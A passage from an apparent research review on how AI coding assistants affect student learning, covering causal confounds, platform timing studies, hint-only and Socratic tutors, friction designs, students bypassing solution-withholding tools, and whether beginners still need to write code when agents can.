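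The same pattern could appear if AI had no effect on anyone. Imagine a course with 200 students. Three weeks in, half of them are coping and half are struggling. The first half will average 75 on the exam and the second half 55, with or without AI. But students who are struggling have more reason to ask for help, so more of them become heavy users:

| | Heavy AI users | Light AI users | Average exam score |
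|---|---|---|---|
| Coping | 20 | 80 | 75 |
| Struggling | 60 | 40 | 55 |

The average scores of heavy and light users are then:

heavy users: (20 × 75 + 60 × 55) / 80 = 60

light users: (80 × 75 + 40 × 55) / 120 ≈ 68.3

Heavy users score more than 8 points lower, but the AI did not lower their scores. This is reverse causation, since doing badly led students to use the AI.

Comparing students who were doing equally well to begin with would remove the false gap, because heavy and light users within each row of the table have the same average. In practice, researchers have to rely on something like an early quiz, which misclassifies some students. Suppose a fifth of the coping students are classed as struggling and a fifth of the struggling students as coping. Heavy users then score 6.3 points lower than light users among students classed as coping and 5.1 points lower among the rest. About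 two-thirds of the false gap remains after the adjustment.

Selection can also make a tool look better than it is. Barshay describes a study of Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor, among 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week on it scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Keen students may have practised more, and might have scored just as well without Goblins.

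AI could still have harmed students at NTNU. The results would also fit a student who falls behind, copies a few solutions and then understands even less of the next lecture, in which case causation runs in both directions. The finding about students who turn to AI automatically also resembles the low-scoring patterns in Shen and Tamkin's trial, and differences in ability could explain both.

### Word problems before and after ChatGPT

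To get round this, researchers need something that changes how much students use AI for reasons unrelated to their ability. Lehmann and colleagues used ChatGPT's outages. Researchers could also use ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but so much else changed in education around then that a simple before-and-after comparison would prove very little.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, dealt with this by comparing two kinds of problem on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Word problems are all text, so a student can paste one into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems require the student to read a plot and move parts of it, which is much harder to delegate to a chatbot. If students had become more hurried in general, or the platform had become quicker to use, times on both kinds of problem should have fallen, whereas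 chatbot use should have shortened times on word problems relative to graph problems.

They fitted this model to 3.2 million records of students working on problems between 2015 and 2025:

average log time = topic effect + quarter effect + β × quarters since ChatGPT's release (word problems only)

The topic effect allows for some topics always taking longer, and the quarter effect for anything that changed on all problems at once. What remains, β, is the extra change in word problems per quarter. For college students it was −0.0284, which over 11 quarters comes to:

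e^(11 × −0.0284) − 1 ≈ −27%

So a word problem that would otherwise have taken ten minutes took a little over seven.

| Students | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1% | −9% to +7% |
| Middle school | −9% | −15% to −3% |
| High school | −31% | −37% to −25% |
| College | −27% | −34% to −19% |

The age pattern makes sense if older students work with less supervision. Times on graph problems stayed stable. Before ChatGPT, older students had, if anything, been getting slightly slower on word problems by comparison.

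A second set of data comes from a test that American colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. After ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems in unsupervised tests fell by about 12% relative to graph problems. It did not change in supervised tests, so students had not simply become quicker at word problems. The platform doesn't record chatbot use, but it is hard to think of another explanation for a speed-up that appears only in unsupervised tests.

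The evidence that students learned less is weaker. The researchers took 6,698 answers from supervised placement tests, all to questions that the software had added at random. After ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem (the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong) fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students would otherwise have answered correctly, the odds would fall from 1.5 to 1.125, which means about 53% would answer correctly. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 46% to just under 60% in this example.

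In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85% instead. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that this reversal rules out explanations such as a change in the curriculum. I am not fully convinced, because the two results could have different causes.

 

Students using chatbots during the test would explain why scores rose without supervision. The fall under supervision could have a separate cause, such as weaker reading, which would hurt word problems more than graph problems. But scores on the two kinds of problem moved in parallel until about the time ChatGPT appeared, so a separate cause would have to have started at about the same time. This makes a separate cause less likely, though the scores go back only to mid-2020, so the parallel trend covers just over two years.

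The study times and the test scores also come from different groups of students. As the researchers acknowledge, this means nobody can check whether a student who pasted in a problem later failed a similar one. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there.

Strömberg and colleagues found a similar drop in the time Chinese pupils spent on homework, with exam losses mainly among those who finished it fastest. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Studie* gives the figures for the study's 26,811 pupils, aged 12 to 18. After six months, AI users spent 45 minutes on a homework task instead of 64, a fall of 30%. Their homework scores were 18% higher, but their exam results were 20% lower than those of pupils who didn't use AI.

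A beginner's programming exercise is much more like a word problem than a graph problem, since both the question and the answer are text, so time spent on programming homework has probably fallen too. But time is a crude measure of thinking, because a student who finishes an exercise in half the time may have skipped the planning, or may have planned carefully and skipped only the typing.

### How students describe their own thinking

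Choudhuri and colleagues asked students directly about their thinking in a survey, collecting 299 responses from STEM students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. Students rated statements about how much they trusted AI, how routinely they used it in coursework, and three habits of mind. The first, reflection, meant monitoring one's own understanding, which is close to metacognition. The second, need for understanding, meant wanting to know why something works. The third, critical thinking, combined openness to other views with a readiness to question evidence.

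| Relationship | Standardized coefficient |
|---|---|
| More trust in AI, more routine use | 0.64 |
| More routine use, less reflection | −0.66 |
| More routine use, less need for understanding | −0.21 |
| More routine use, less critical thinking | −0.41 |

A coefficient of −0.66 means that students whose routine use was one SD higher tended to rate their reflection 0.66 SD lower. That is a strong relationship for a survey of this kind. It held for students early and late in their degrees, and for those with more and less AI experience.

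Some of the published numbers are inconsistent, though. The estimate for need for understanding is negative, but its confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.34. The estimated link from trust through use to reflection is −0.39, outside its interval of −0.54 to −0.45. These may be printing errors, but they make the exact figures hard to rely on.

It is also unclear what the scales measure. Choudhuri and colleagues published estimates of how strongly each pair of scales is related, from 0 for unrelated to about 1 for indistinguishable. The estimate was 0.81 for reflection and AI use, but only 0.32 for reflection and need for understanding, and 0.07 for critical thinking and need for understanding. Students who said they questioned evidence were thus hardly more or less likely than others to say they wanted to understand things, which would be surprising if both were aspects of the same engagement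 with coursework.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Students who don't enjoy puzzling over their work have more reason to let AI do it. The survey fits less well with the simplest form of reverse causation, in which struggling students use AI more, because heavier users tended to enjoy technology, tolerate risk and feel confident with computers. But a student who is confident with computers can still struggle in an algorithms course. Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that confident users are particularly prone to disengaging, though that conclusion assumes that AI use reduces reflection.

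Workers report a similar pattern. In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, which Choudhuri and colleagues cite, those with more confidence in AI thought less critically during their tasks. This may be sensible for workers, since a tool that is usually right needs less checking, but students may need to practice thinking critically.

When people rate their own critical thinking, their answers can show how they see their habits, and whether those who trust AI see themselves differently from those who don't. A teacher learns something useful when a student admits that she no longer reads the code she submits. But ratings depend on each person's standards. A careful student may give himself a 3 for questioning evidence because he notices how often he forgets to, while a careless student gives herself a 5.

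Some students also hide their AI use. Rismanchian and colleagues describe an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it. If students did the same in a survey about exam results, they would be counted as non-users, which could narrow or widen the gap between users and non-users depending on how well they did.

To test how far to trust the ratings, researchers could give students a program that is meant to average only passing grades but divides by the total number of grades. They would tell the students that an assistant wrote it and ask whether it is ready to hand in. If students who rate themselves as critical thinkers catch the error more often than equally skilled classmates who rate themselves lower, the questionnaire measures something that matters for programming. If they don't, lower ratings among heavy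 AI users may reflect how they see themselves more than how they check code.

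## Assistants designed to keep the learner thinking

Most of the experiments described so far gave learners an assistant that would write a whole program on request. Many courses now offer one that refuses, or one that makes the learner do some work before the code appears. The designs differ in which part of the work they leave to the learner:

| Design | What the learner has to do | Steps it tries to protect |
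|---|---|---|
| Hints without solutions | Turn an explanation, a question or an outline into code | Writing, and sometimes debugging |
| Exercises on generated code | Explain, reorder, trace or repair the code before using it | Predicting and testing |
| Planning and reflection prompts | Describe an approach before getting help, or review it afterwards | Planning and reflecting |
| Practice environments | Write, run and repair a program beside the chat | Testing and debugging |

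Many studies of these assistants show that the design changes students' behaviour but don't test what students can do afterwards without the assistant. A change in behaviour is easy to show, because an assistant that asks a question before revealing each line will get more answers from students than one that doesn't.

### Hints without solutions

Kazemitabaar, Henley and colleagues (2024) built CodeAid, an assistant for a university course in C. A student who wants help writing a program tells CodeAid what the program should do and gets an outline in plain language. For the passing-grades exercise, the steps might be to go through the list, add up the grades of 70 or above, count them, and divide the total by the count. The student still has to write the loop, but CodeAid has made the plan.

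Help with repairs works in much the same way. The student pastes in her program and describes what it should do. In the first version of CodeAid, the language model then wrote a corrected program, but the student saw only a list of what had changed and why. If she had divided by the total number of grades instead of the number of passing grades, the list would include that correction. She still has to write the repair, but the tool has already found the fault for her. A rule against showing code therefore preserves her practice in writing code much better than her practice in planning or diagnosis.

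About 700 students had access to CodeAid for a 12-week course and used it more than 8,000 times. The study had no comparison group, so it shows that students will use an assistant that withholds code, but not whether they learn more with it. The evidence on the assistant in CS50, Harvard's introductory course, has a similar limit. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the assistant gave students the sense of having a personal tutor, but students can feel well taught without having learned more.

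Researchers have tested Iris, the tutor from the Munich trial, more thoroughly. *Iris* (2024) reports that most surveyed students trusted it and felt comfortable asking it questions, and calls for a controlled comparison with ChatGPT and with no AI. TUM (2025) described an "encouraging uptick" in Iris users' learning scores after the first such comparison, which had 33 students, but the larger trial found no clear advantage. The hint-only tutor in the Turkish school avoided most of the harm that came with an ordinary chatbot, but it didn't clearly raise unassisted scores either.

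An assistant that withholds code can explain things or ask about them. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches by randomly assigning each of 132 students in an introductory Python course to one of four assistants. Two gave brief explanations, and two were Socratic, meaning they were instructed to reply only with guiding questions. One assistant of each kind had access to the exercise and the student's code, while the other had access only to the chat.

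| Assistant | Rating for helping to finish (out of 5) | Messages per problem | Characters per message | Explained the bug fully afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains, sees the code | 4.27 | 4.1 | 81 | 67% |
| Explains, sees only the chat | 4.16 | 4.7 | 126 | 61% |
| Socratic, sees the code | 3.53 | 5.1 | 54 | 48% |
| Socratic, sees only the chat | 4.12 | 11.1 | 69 | 50% |

The last column comes from a question about a function that adds up the numbers around a grid cell and fails when the cell is near the edge. Just after repairing the function, students saw the faulty version again in a survey, which asked them to identify the error again and explain their solution. With the groups combined, about 64% of students given explanations did this fully, compared with 49% of those given Socratic questions. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 percentage points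 in favour of questions to 32 in favour of explanations.

A survey question straight after the task is a weak test of learning, and the experiment had no group without AI and none with an unrestricted chatbot. Still, its results don't support the idea that questions make students understand more than explanations do. The experiment also shows that a high message count can be mistaken for deep engagement. Students whose Socratic assistant couldn't see their code sent more than twice as many messages as any other group, but one of them complained of "circle reasoning" because the assistant kept answering questions with more questions.

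Eastwood and colleagues report a more favourable result from another experiment, in which Karena Tran and colleagues found that students learned more from slower, Socratic exchanges, especially if they knew little beforehand. Faster exchanges helped advanced students at first, but they remembered less later. If that holds up, a test given minutes after the exercise could make the wrong design look better.

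Instructing a model to withhold answers also doesn't guarantee that it will. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) classified a Socratic tutor's last reply in each of 379 conversations with cybersecurity students. The tutor advised the student what to do without giving the solution in 46.4% of these replies, and broke the problem into steps or explained a concept in 26.9%. The other 26.7% included questions, generic replies and full solutions. Similar requests sometimes led to guidance and sometimes to the answer, so a student who wants the answer may only have to ask again.

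### Exercises on the generated code

Other assistants do write the program but make the learner work on it first. Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, built seven versions of this idea. For the passing-grades program, they might look like this:

| Technique | What the learner does before using the code |
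|---|---|
| Guided write-over | Types over a faint copy of each line while reading what it does |
| Code puzzle | Puts the shuffled lines in order and indents them |
| Verify and review | Finds and fixes three or four errors that the AI has added |
| Interactive pseudocode | Turns an outline into Python |
| Explain before usage | Answers questions about parts of the code |
| Lead and reveal | Works out what should happen next, after which the next line appears |
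| Trace and predict | Steps through the code with the grades 60, 70 and 90, and predicts that the total will be 160 |

In the first of two experiments, 82 students from a data-structures course completed four exercises with AI. Groups of 10 or 11 students each used one technique, while a comparison group of 11 received the code and an explanation without having to do anything. Everyone then wrote two similar programs without AI. The comparison group scored an average of 31.5%, the lead-and-reveal group 58.3%, and the puzzle and trace-and-predict groups 54.1% each.

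Those differences are large, but the groups were tiny and none of the differences was statistically significant. For lead and reveal, the reported *p*-value after adjustment for a pre-test (0.058) implies a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 54 points. Because the researchers were making seven comparisons, they had set a stricter significance threshold of 0.007.

The researchers then revised the two techniques they considered best and tried them on 42 other students. Each student used both techniques and the plain AI code, on three different topics. Later, the students filled in missing lines in related programs without AI.

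| | Average time on the exercise (seconds) | Unassisted score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI code | 471 | 57.6% |
| Lead and reveal | 857 | 55.0% |
| Trace and predict | 1,251 | 64.3% |

The scores again didn't differ significantly (*p* = 0.150), and lead and reveal went from ranking first to ranking last. Its revised version was more demanding because students had to describe each step in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

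These experiments come close to the ideal test of whether skipping the thinking makes people learn less. Everyone received the same code, and randomly chosen participants had to plan or predict. If skipping those steps were the main reason people learn little from AI code, requiring the steps should have reliably improved learning. There was a hint of improvement in the first experiment but not in the second, though both were small enough to miss a moderate effect.

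Even a clear gain would have been hard to interpret, because the techniques took longer than plain AI code. Lead and reveal took about one and a half times as long in the first experiment and 1.8 times as long in the second. Trace and predict took well over twice as long. The researchers didn't test whether students would have learned more by spending the extra time on more exercises with plain code.

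Kazemitabaar and colleagues put more weight on self-assessment. Before the unassisted test, students rated how confident they were that they could write or change similar code alone. Their confidence correlated slightly more strongly with their test scores after lead and reveal (*r* = 0.26) than after plain code (0.16) or trace and predict (0.15). Only the correlation for lead and reveal was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that this technique made students better judges of their own ability.

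I doubt that conclusion. The published *p*-values fit 84 data points, twice the number of students, which suggests that the analysis treated each student's two test tasks as if they came from different people. The gap between 0.26 and 0.16 is also far too small to distinguish from chance. Only a much larger experiment could show that this technique reduces the illusion of understanding.

The puzzle idea has somewhat better support elsewhere. When a student asks for help, CodeTailor, a tool by Xinying Hou and colleagues, provides a shuffled version of the corrected program. In an evaluation that Kazemitabaar and colleagues cite, students learned more this way than when they simply received the code.

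### Prompts to plan and reflect

Developers can also prompt an assistant to ask for the learner's thinking before it helps. In *How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?*, Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues built LeetCoach, an assistant instructed to break a problem into steps and ask how the learner would approach each one. If a student's program fails on a list with a negative number, LeetCoach might ask how negative numbers affect the running sum. It refuses requests for the complete function.

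Nineteen students each tried three problems on the same topic, with about ten minutes for each. They worked alone on the first, with LeetCoach on the second, and alone on the third. To measure improvement, the researchers divided each student's gain by the gain still available:

improvement = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

While LeetCoach was available, the nine novices averaged only 0.06 of the possible gain, on a scale where going from 40% to 70% counts as 0.5. They did better on the third problem, and the researchers interpret this improvement as a delayed benefit of having to reason.

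The paper's abstract calls the novices' gains "substantial", but they weren't statistically significant, and there was no comparison group. Students may have improved because they were on their third problem of the same kind. The second problem was also deliberately harder, which could explain why LeetCoach seemed to help so little at the time. The "unassisted" tests may not have been fully unassisted, either. The researchers describe removing the chat, but don't make clear whether they also removed the platform's AI button that turned rough pseudocode into Python.

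Tran-Le and colleagues also cite the two experiments on generated code as proof that "trace and predict" and "lead and reveal" improve students' ability to solve similar tasks, but neither experiment found a significant improvement.

The evidence may be better for simpler prompts. Tran-Le and colleagues describe work by Tung Phung and colleagues in which prompts to plan before debugging improved programming accuracy. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment in which reflecting after a programming task improved scores on both immediate and delayed tests. But they point out that there is little evidence on whether today's restricted assistants build students' own ability to plan, monitor and evaluate.

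Research on the harms has a similar gap. In *Beyond the Benefits*, Bernstein, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 224 papers on the harms of generative AI in computing education. Disruption to metacognition was among the most common concerns. But they found too little evidence for many of the reported harms, even counting surveys and interviews, so designers are often trying to fix a harm that researchers have not measured well.

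In one field experiment, Gallegos tried to change students' habits rather than the software, by giving university students guidance on using a course assistant to learn for their final exam. Their conversations with the assistant became more like tutoring, their exam results rose by 0.21 SD, and their chance of passing the exam rose by 12 percentage points. This is one of the few results here in which behaviour and exam scores both improved. It doesn't establish that the change in conversations caused the higher scores, because the guidance might also have led students to prepare more.

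### Practice beside a workbench

*AI Cosmos* (2026), from a team at Tsinghua University, starts from the idea that conversation alone is poor practice for programming. It describes an environment in which learners talk to AI agents with different roles, such as explainer or mentor, and write, run and debug code in the same place. The team compared it with two chatbots that used the same language model. One was ordinary, and the other had instructions to teach and, like AI Cosmos, to withhold complete solutions.

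The students, mostly in their first year, practised competitive programming over two sessions. A week later they took a test with two new problems. Two experts marked the code and judged whether it properly used the intended method, without knowing which group each student belonged to.

| Group | Students | Average test score (out of 100) | Problems mastered (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 17 | 61.5 | 0.76 |
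| Chatbot that taught and withheld solutions | 18 | 49.8 | 0.50 |
| AI Cosmos | 19 | 68.0 | 1.11 |

Test scores didn't differ significantly overall (*p* = 0.20). The team emphasizes that AI Cosmos users mastered significantly more problems than users of the teaching chatbot, but that chatbot did worst of the three. AI Cosmos users scored 6.5 points higher on the test than users of the ordinary chatbot, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −14 to 27.

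The teaching chatbot's results also suggest that withholding solutions may not be enough. Its users scored 11.7 points lower than those whose chatbot would write the whole program. The groups were small enough that chance could explain this difference, or could equally hide a modest benefit from the teaching chatbot.

Dropout further weakens the comparison. The team recruited 140 students, of whom 100 took the first test and 54 completed the study. Some of the missing students already knew the material, but others may have left because they disliked their assigned tool. The study had no group without AI, and the team describes the final test as contest-style but does not say that AI was unavailable.

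One of the team's own arguments adds to that doubt. Earlier test scores predicted mastery among AI Cosmos users (*r* = 0.59) but not in the other groups, and the team suggests that scores stop reflecting ability when an assistant can supply the code. That would make most sense if students could use the assistant during the test. This explanation also doesn't account for why the correlation was just as weak with the teaching chatbot, which withheld complete solutions.

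A companion trial with 111 students preparing for law exams shows why measuring how much students interact with an assistant is a poor substitute for testing what they learned. AI Cosmos users exchanged 51 turns with the system on average, compared with about 30 in the other groups, and gained 7 points more than users of the ordinary chatbot. But students who exchanged more turns gained only slightly more. Among the 54 students tested again four weeks later, the groups no longer differed significantly.

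### Learning modes in commercial chatbots

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all launched learning modes in 2025. In chat, OpenAI's study mode, Google's Guided Learning and Anthropic's learning mode lead a student through a problem with questions and hints. The version for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops at chosen points for the user to write part of the program. This is particularly relevant to agents, which otherwise leave the learner nothing to write.

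*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the British school trial, tested LearnLM, Google's family of models adapted for teaching. The trial is weak evidence for these modes because human tutors checked LearnLM's messages, and a student using Guided Learning alone has no such supervisor. The trial also wasn't independent, since the LearnLM team ran it. It covered school mathematics, so students weren't asking the model to write programs.

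Users can also leave these modes off. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of STEM students in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. The first group is more likely to switch on a learning mode but needs it less. Only two instructors had the Maryland tutor in its guiding mode at the end of term, which illustrates how much the default matters.

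### Getting round the guardrails

Critics of restricted assistants often cite the figure that half of students reveal the full solution when they can. It comes from Kapoor and colleagues' study of 885 students in a large introductory C course. The students had three short exercises and an assistant that gave hints without code. A "See Solution" button made the model write the answer as well.

Half of the students pressed it at least once, but only 14% did so on all three exercises. For any one exercise, the share was between 17% and 39%. The button was also hardly a secret way out:

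- Lecturers had told the class that they were welcome to use it.
- The whole activity was worth 0.1% of the course grade.
- The instructions for one exercise told students to start by asking the assistant to write the code, which it would refuse to do.
- The solution button sent the model the exercise description, while the assistant that gave hints never received it.

So we can't tell from the study how many students would get round a guardrail in ordinary coursework. The number could be lower, because students in this course had permission, or higher, because ordinary assignments carry more marks.

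Students also didn't always press the button to copy. Some had already finished and wanted to compare solutions, and others had tried several times and were stuck. Some blamed a lack of time, although students who started on the last day were no more likely to press the button than most of those who started earlier. A few cited laziness, including one who wrote, "I honestly just got lazy", and another who asked the lecturers not to "give us the option to be lazy".

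Students who revealed all three solutions averaged 66 in the course's supervised pen-and-paper exams, compared with 72 or 73 for the rest. This is probably because weaker students needed the solutions more; three short exercises can't have lowered a whole course's exam marks by that much.

The approved assistant can't stop students from switching to another chatbot, though switching takes more effort than pressing a button. Eastwood and colleagues used the same three exercises and found that 20 of their 132 students (15%) admitted using another chatbot. Seventeen of the 20 said the approved assistant hadn't given them enough help. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers excluded students who never used the approved assistant, and some of them may have gone straight to ChatGPT. In *Editrail* (2026), one instructor called it "effectively impossible" to keep students from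 using AI on homework.

In a supervised trial, a student who dislikes the hints has to put up with them, but at home the same student can open ChatGPT in another tab. A strict tutor could therefore teach better than a lenient one in the laboratory and still do less good in a course. Teachers might also learn less about their students from a strict tutor, because they can't see the conversations students have with other tools.

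### Friction and the learners who don't need it

Students in the experiments on generated code often saw the point of the extra work, which designers call friction, but they also resented it. One described typing over the AI's code as "extremely annoying", and another wanted a skip button for the easy parts of trace and predict. After the second experiment, 15 of the 42 students said they were reluctant to use trace and predict because it took so long. Some students with lead and reveal already had a different solution in mind, so the design interfered with their plan and they had to guess what the AI was doing.

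Learners often prefer less effective methods, so their complaints alone aren't a reason to drop a design. Eastwood and colleagues cite a study in which students found Socratic hints less helpful and more time-consuming than other feedback, while experts viewed them more favorably. But cognitive load theory gives a reason to take some complaints seriously. A student who can already trace a loop learns little from tracing another, and loses time she could spend on something new.

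Letting learners choose how much friction they face, as Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest, would remove the annoyance but bring back the original problem, because a student who wrongly thinks she understands loops will skip the exercise on loops. A better rule might be to let students skip a step after getting one prediction right. Kapoor and colleagues propose a similar rule for the opposite case, in which the assistant would give a solution only after a student had been stuck for a long time.

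A deeper objection is that an assistant that prompts every plan and check also decides for learners when to do them. In the second experiment, students using lead and reveal had to answer nearly nine questions per exercise, but they never had to notice for themselves that a question needed asking. Such noticing is, by definition, a large part of self-regulated learning.

A small result from the first experiment fits this worry. Students who got the plain AI code ran it 3.9 times on average before moving on, compared with 0.6 times for those who had used trace and predict and 0.3 times for those who had used the pseudocode technique. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that students who used these techniques had already seen the code run or tested it during the exercise. That may well be right, but it also means that the technique either did the checking for them or prompted them to do it,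 so they had less practice in deciding to test a program. Similarly, LeetCoach users tested their code less often on the final problem, which the researchers read as efficiency but which could also mean that they checked less.

None of these experiments measured whether students kept planning and checking after the prompts stopped. A design can make learners think more in every exercise without making them any better at starting that thinking on their own.

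### Whether the support fades

Scaffolding is supposed to be reduced as the learner improves. For example, an assistant could give a full outline in the first week, a single question in the fourth, and no help in the eighth unless the student asked. Most of the tools described here give the same kind of help on the last exercise as on the first.

Several of these assistants do adjust their help within an exercise, but they give more when a student is stuck rather than less as the student improves. Giving a stuck student more help is sensible, but it can also lead students to wait for the answer. In the verify-and-review technique, hints begin with a general description of the problem and end with the correct line. Some students learned to wait for that line, and one said that the hints meant they "don't need to think". Researchers know little even about this kind of adjustment. According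 to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, no earlier study had examined whether a tutor with guardrails changes its help as a student stays stuck.

The programming trial of *AI Cosmos* comes closest to fading. Students solved one problem with the AI, a second on the same idea with help only if they needed it, and a third on their own. They had to get full marks on all three before moving on. Similarly, everyone in the children's course with Codex had to modify a program by hand after each task. But all three groups in the *AI Cosmos* trial followed the same sequence, including the one with the ordinary chatbot, so the trial can't show whether withdrawing help made any difference. Doing so may have kept the ordinary chatbot's users from falling further behind.

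## Teaching and examining programming when agents can write the code

Assistants with guardrails are designed to keep learners writing and debugging code, but some computing teachers now ask whether learners need to do that at all. If agents will write most programs, an exam without AI could be like a long-division exam without a calculator, and students who do badly on it may have lost little that matters. In its final report, MIT's committee on AI in teaching asks whether most of the university's students need to be able to write complex programs by hand (MIT, 2026).

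### An unreliable compiler

Fisler, Krishnamurthi and Littman (2026), in *Teaching Novice Computing and Programming in the Agentic AI Era*, compare an agent to a "flaky compiler". A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. Their argument has five steps:

1. An agent does a compiler's job. It turns a description in ordinary language into a working program, so far more people can build software, just as early compilers spared programmers from writing low-level instructions.
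2. But it does this job unreliably. Ordinary language is ambiguous, language models make mistakes, and the same prompt can produce a very different program each time.
3. A prompt is therefore a specification, not a program. The agent decides whatever the prompt leaves open.
4. Software engineers already have methods for getting good programs from fallible builders, because human programmers also misread requirements and make mistakes. These methods include careful specification and testing.
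5. Now that anyone can produce a program that comes without guarantees, trained people will stand out by "the ability to stand behind the products they produce".

They conclude that introductory courses should teach software engineering, which students usually meet much later, from about the moment students start using agents.

Suppose a learner asks an agent for a program that averages the passing grades in a class, but doesn't specify what it should do if nobody passed. The agent might write a program that prints 0 on one run and a program that crashes on the next. The learner can prevent this by specifying the expected result in the request, and can check for it by testing the program on such a class before handing it in.

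*Prompts First, Finally* (2024) had already proposed that courses start with programming in natural language. Fisler and colleagues want more than good prompting, but their conclusion is the weak point because it depends on beginners being able to learn to specify and test programs without first spending a long time writing them. They acknowledge that the field knows little about how to teach software engineering to novices. Their example is user interfaces, which students can now generate, review and improve without being able to program one. But a faulty loop is harder to spot than a confusing button, because it may give no sign that anything is wrong.

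### Judging code without being able to write it

Defenders of traditional programming courses reply that people need to have written code to judge it well. *Beyond the Prompt: Programming as a Pathway to Statistical Thinking*, the abstract of a talk for statistics teachers, argues that mastery is more valuable when code is freely available. This mastery includes being able to read a generated script and tell whether it does what one thinks it does.

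Testing can catch many errors without anyone reading the code, but the tester has to think of the right test. For example, the faulty program for deleting short words from a list fails only when two short words are side by side. Someone who has never written a loop might try it on five lists, see five correct answers and approve it. Knowing that removing a word moves the words after it up would give them a reason to put "a" next to "an". An agent can write tests too, but the learner then has to judge whether those tests are good enough.

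*Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) suggests a way around some of this. If a computer can check a proof that a program meets its specification, people have less need to review the code, though they would still have to get the specification right.

*AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of about 70 computing educators. One of them had taught a systems programming course in which 700 students designed their own final projects. When she finally looked at the code, she immediately saw that it was poor and did not meet the specification, but she doubted that her teaching assistants could see this without significant training. This is only one teacher's impression, but it suggests that judging code takes more skill than completing a few introductory exercises.

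Fisler accepts part of this argument. The Brown University page for her autumn 2026 pilot course says that thinking critically about programs requires a strong mental model of what programs can do, and that people form one by making things, for example by writing code by hand. Her students therefore write some programs themselves. They use only chat-style AI for the first two months and agents in the last month. The two sides disagree more about how much code beginners should write, and when, than about whether they should write any.

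The answer may also depend on the subject. *Code Is Cheap. Show Me the Talk* (2026), about a course on data visualization, argues that students may need to learn how to choose a story and a suitable design more than how to write the code. It accepts that correct, high-quality code remains a goal in computer science courses.

The best evidence on which skills matter is indirect. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) had 100 students from universities in Zurich build small web applications by prompting alone, with the code hidden from them. Students who scored higher on a computer science test built better applications (*r* = 0.39), as did those who wrote better essays (*r* = 0.29). Adjusting for general reasoning ability reduced the correlations to 0.28 for computer science and 0.19 for writing, and only the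 computer science correlation remained statistically significant.

Scores on a traditional test therefore still correlate with how well students work with AI, although the correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation. But the students never saw the code, so the stronger ones can't have done better by reading it. They may have been better at breaking a problem into parts or describing it precisely, skills that a course on specification might teach directly. Everyone had completed an introductory computer science course, so we can't tell from the study how people without one would have done.

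A direct test would randomly assign beginners to spend a term either writing code by hand or specifying and testing programs that agents write, for the same number of hours. Months later, both groups would build something new with an agent and look for planted errors in other programs. If the students who had written code found more errors, learning to write it would be worthwhile even for people who will always use agents. If they did no better on either task, the case for making everyone write code would be much weaker. Testing who could write a loop alone would not settle the dispute, which is over whether that skill matters.

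Fisler's pilot won't provide this comparison. According to the course page, the pilot has no control group, and the comparison "doesn't feel like the right question for the times". Yet it would help a great deal to settle how much code beginners need to write.

Even if agents make writing code less important, teachers have reason to test students without AI. Teachers can ask on paper what a specification leaves open, or which input would break a program. A student who needs an agent to answer these questions can't judge the agent's work independently.

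### What students check and what they can explain

Few studies have examined learners using coding agents, and most of those learners were not beginners. None of the studies here tests whether beginners who learn with an agent can later write or debug new programs alone.

The strongest evidence is an experiment by Balepur and colleagues, whose 54 students had more than five years of coding experience on average. The students had up to 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe, using either an agent that edited their files or a chatbot that gave short, generic snippets. They then answered 12 questions about their own programs. The agent group met more of the task's requirements but scored more than 0.8 SD lower on the questions. With 27 students in each group, the 95% confidence interval for a gap of 0.8 SD would be about 0.25 to 1.35.

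For half of the questions, students had to recognize parts of their code, which favours those who typed it, as in the Sydney experiment. The agent group also did worse when asked what a piece of code was for. It was not clearly worse at predicting how a change to the code would affect the website, which is closer to what a programmer needs to know before modifying a program. The researchers hadn't told students that questions would follow, so the agent group had little reason to study the code once it worked.

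Next, the students had 20 minutes to add features such as a reset button, and this time everyone used the chatbot. Students who had used the agent earlier did about as well as the others, despite starting from better programs. After adjusting for the quality of those programs, Balepur and colleagues found that the former agent users did worse and attributed this to weaker understanding. But the adjustment may exaggerate the harm, because students who built good first programs without the agent were probably better programmers.

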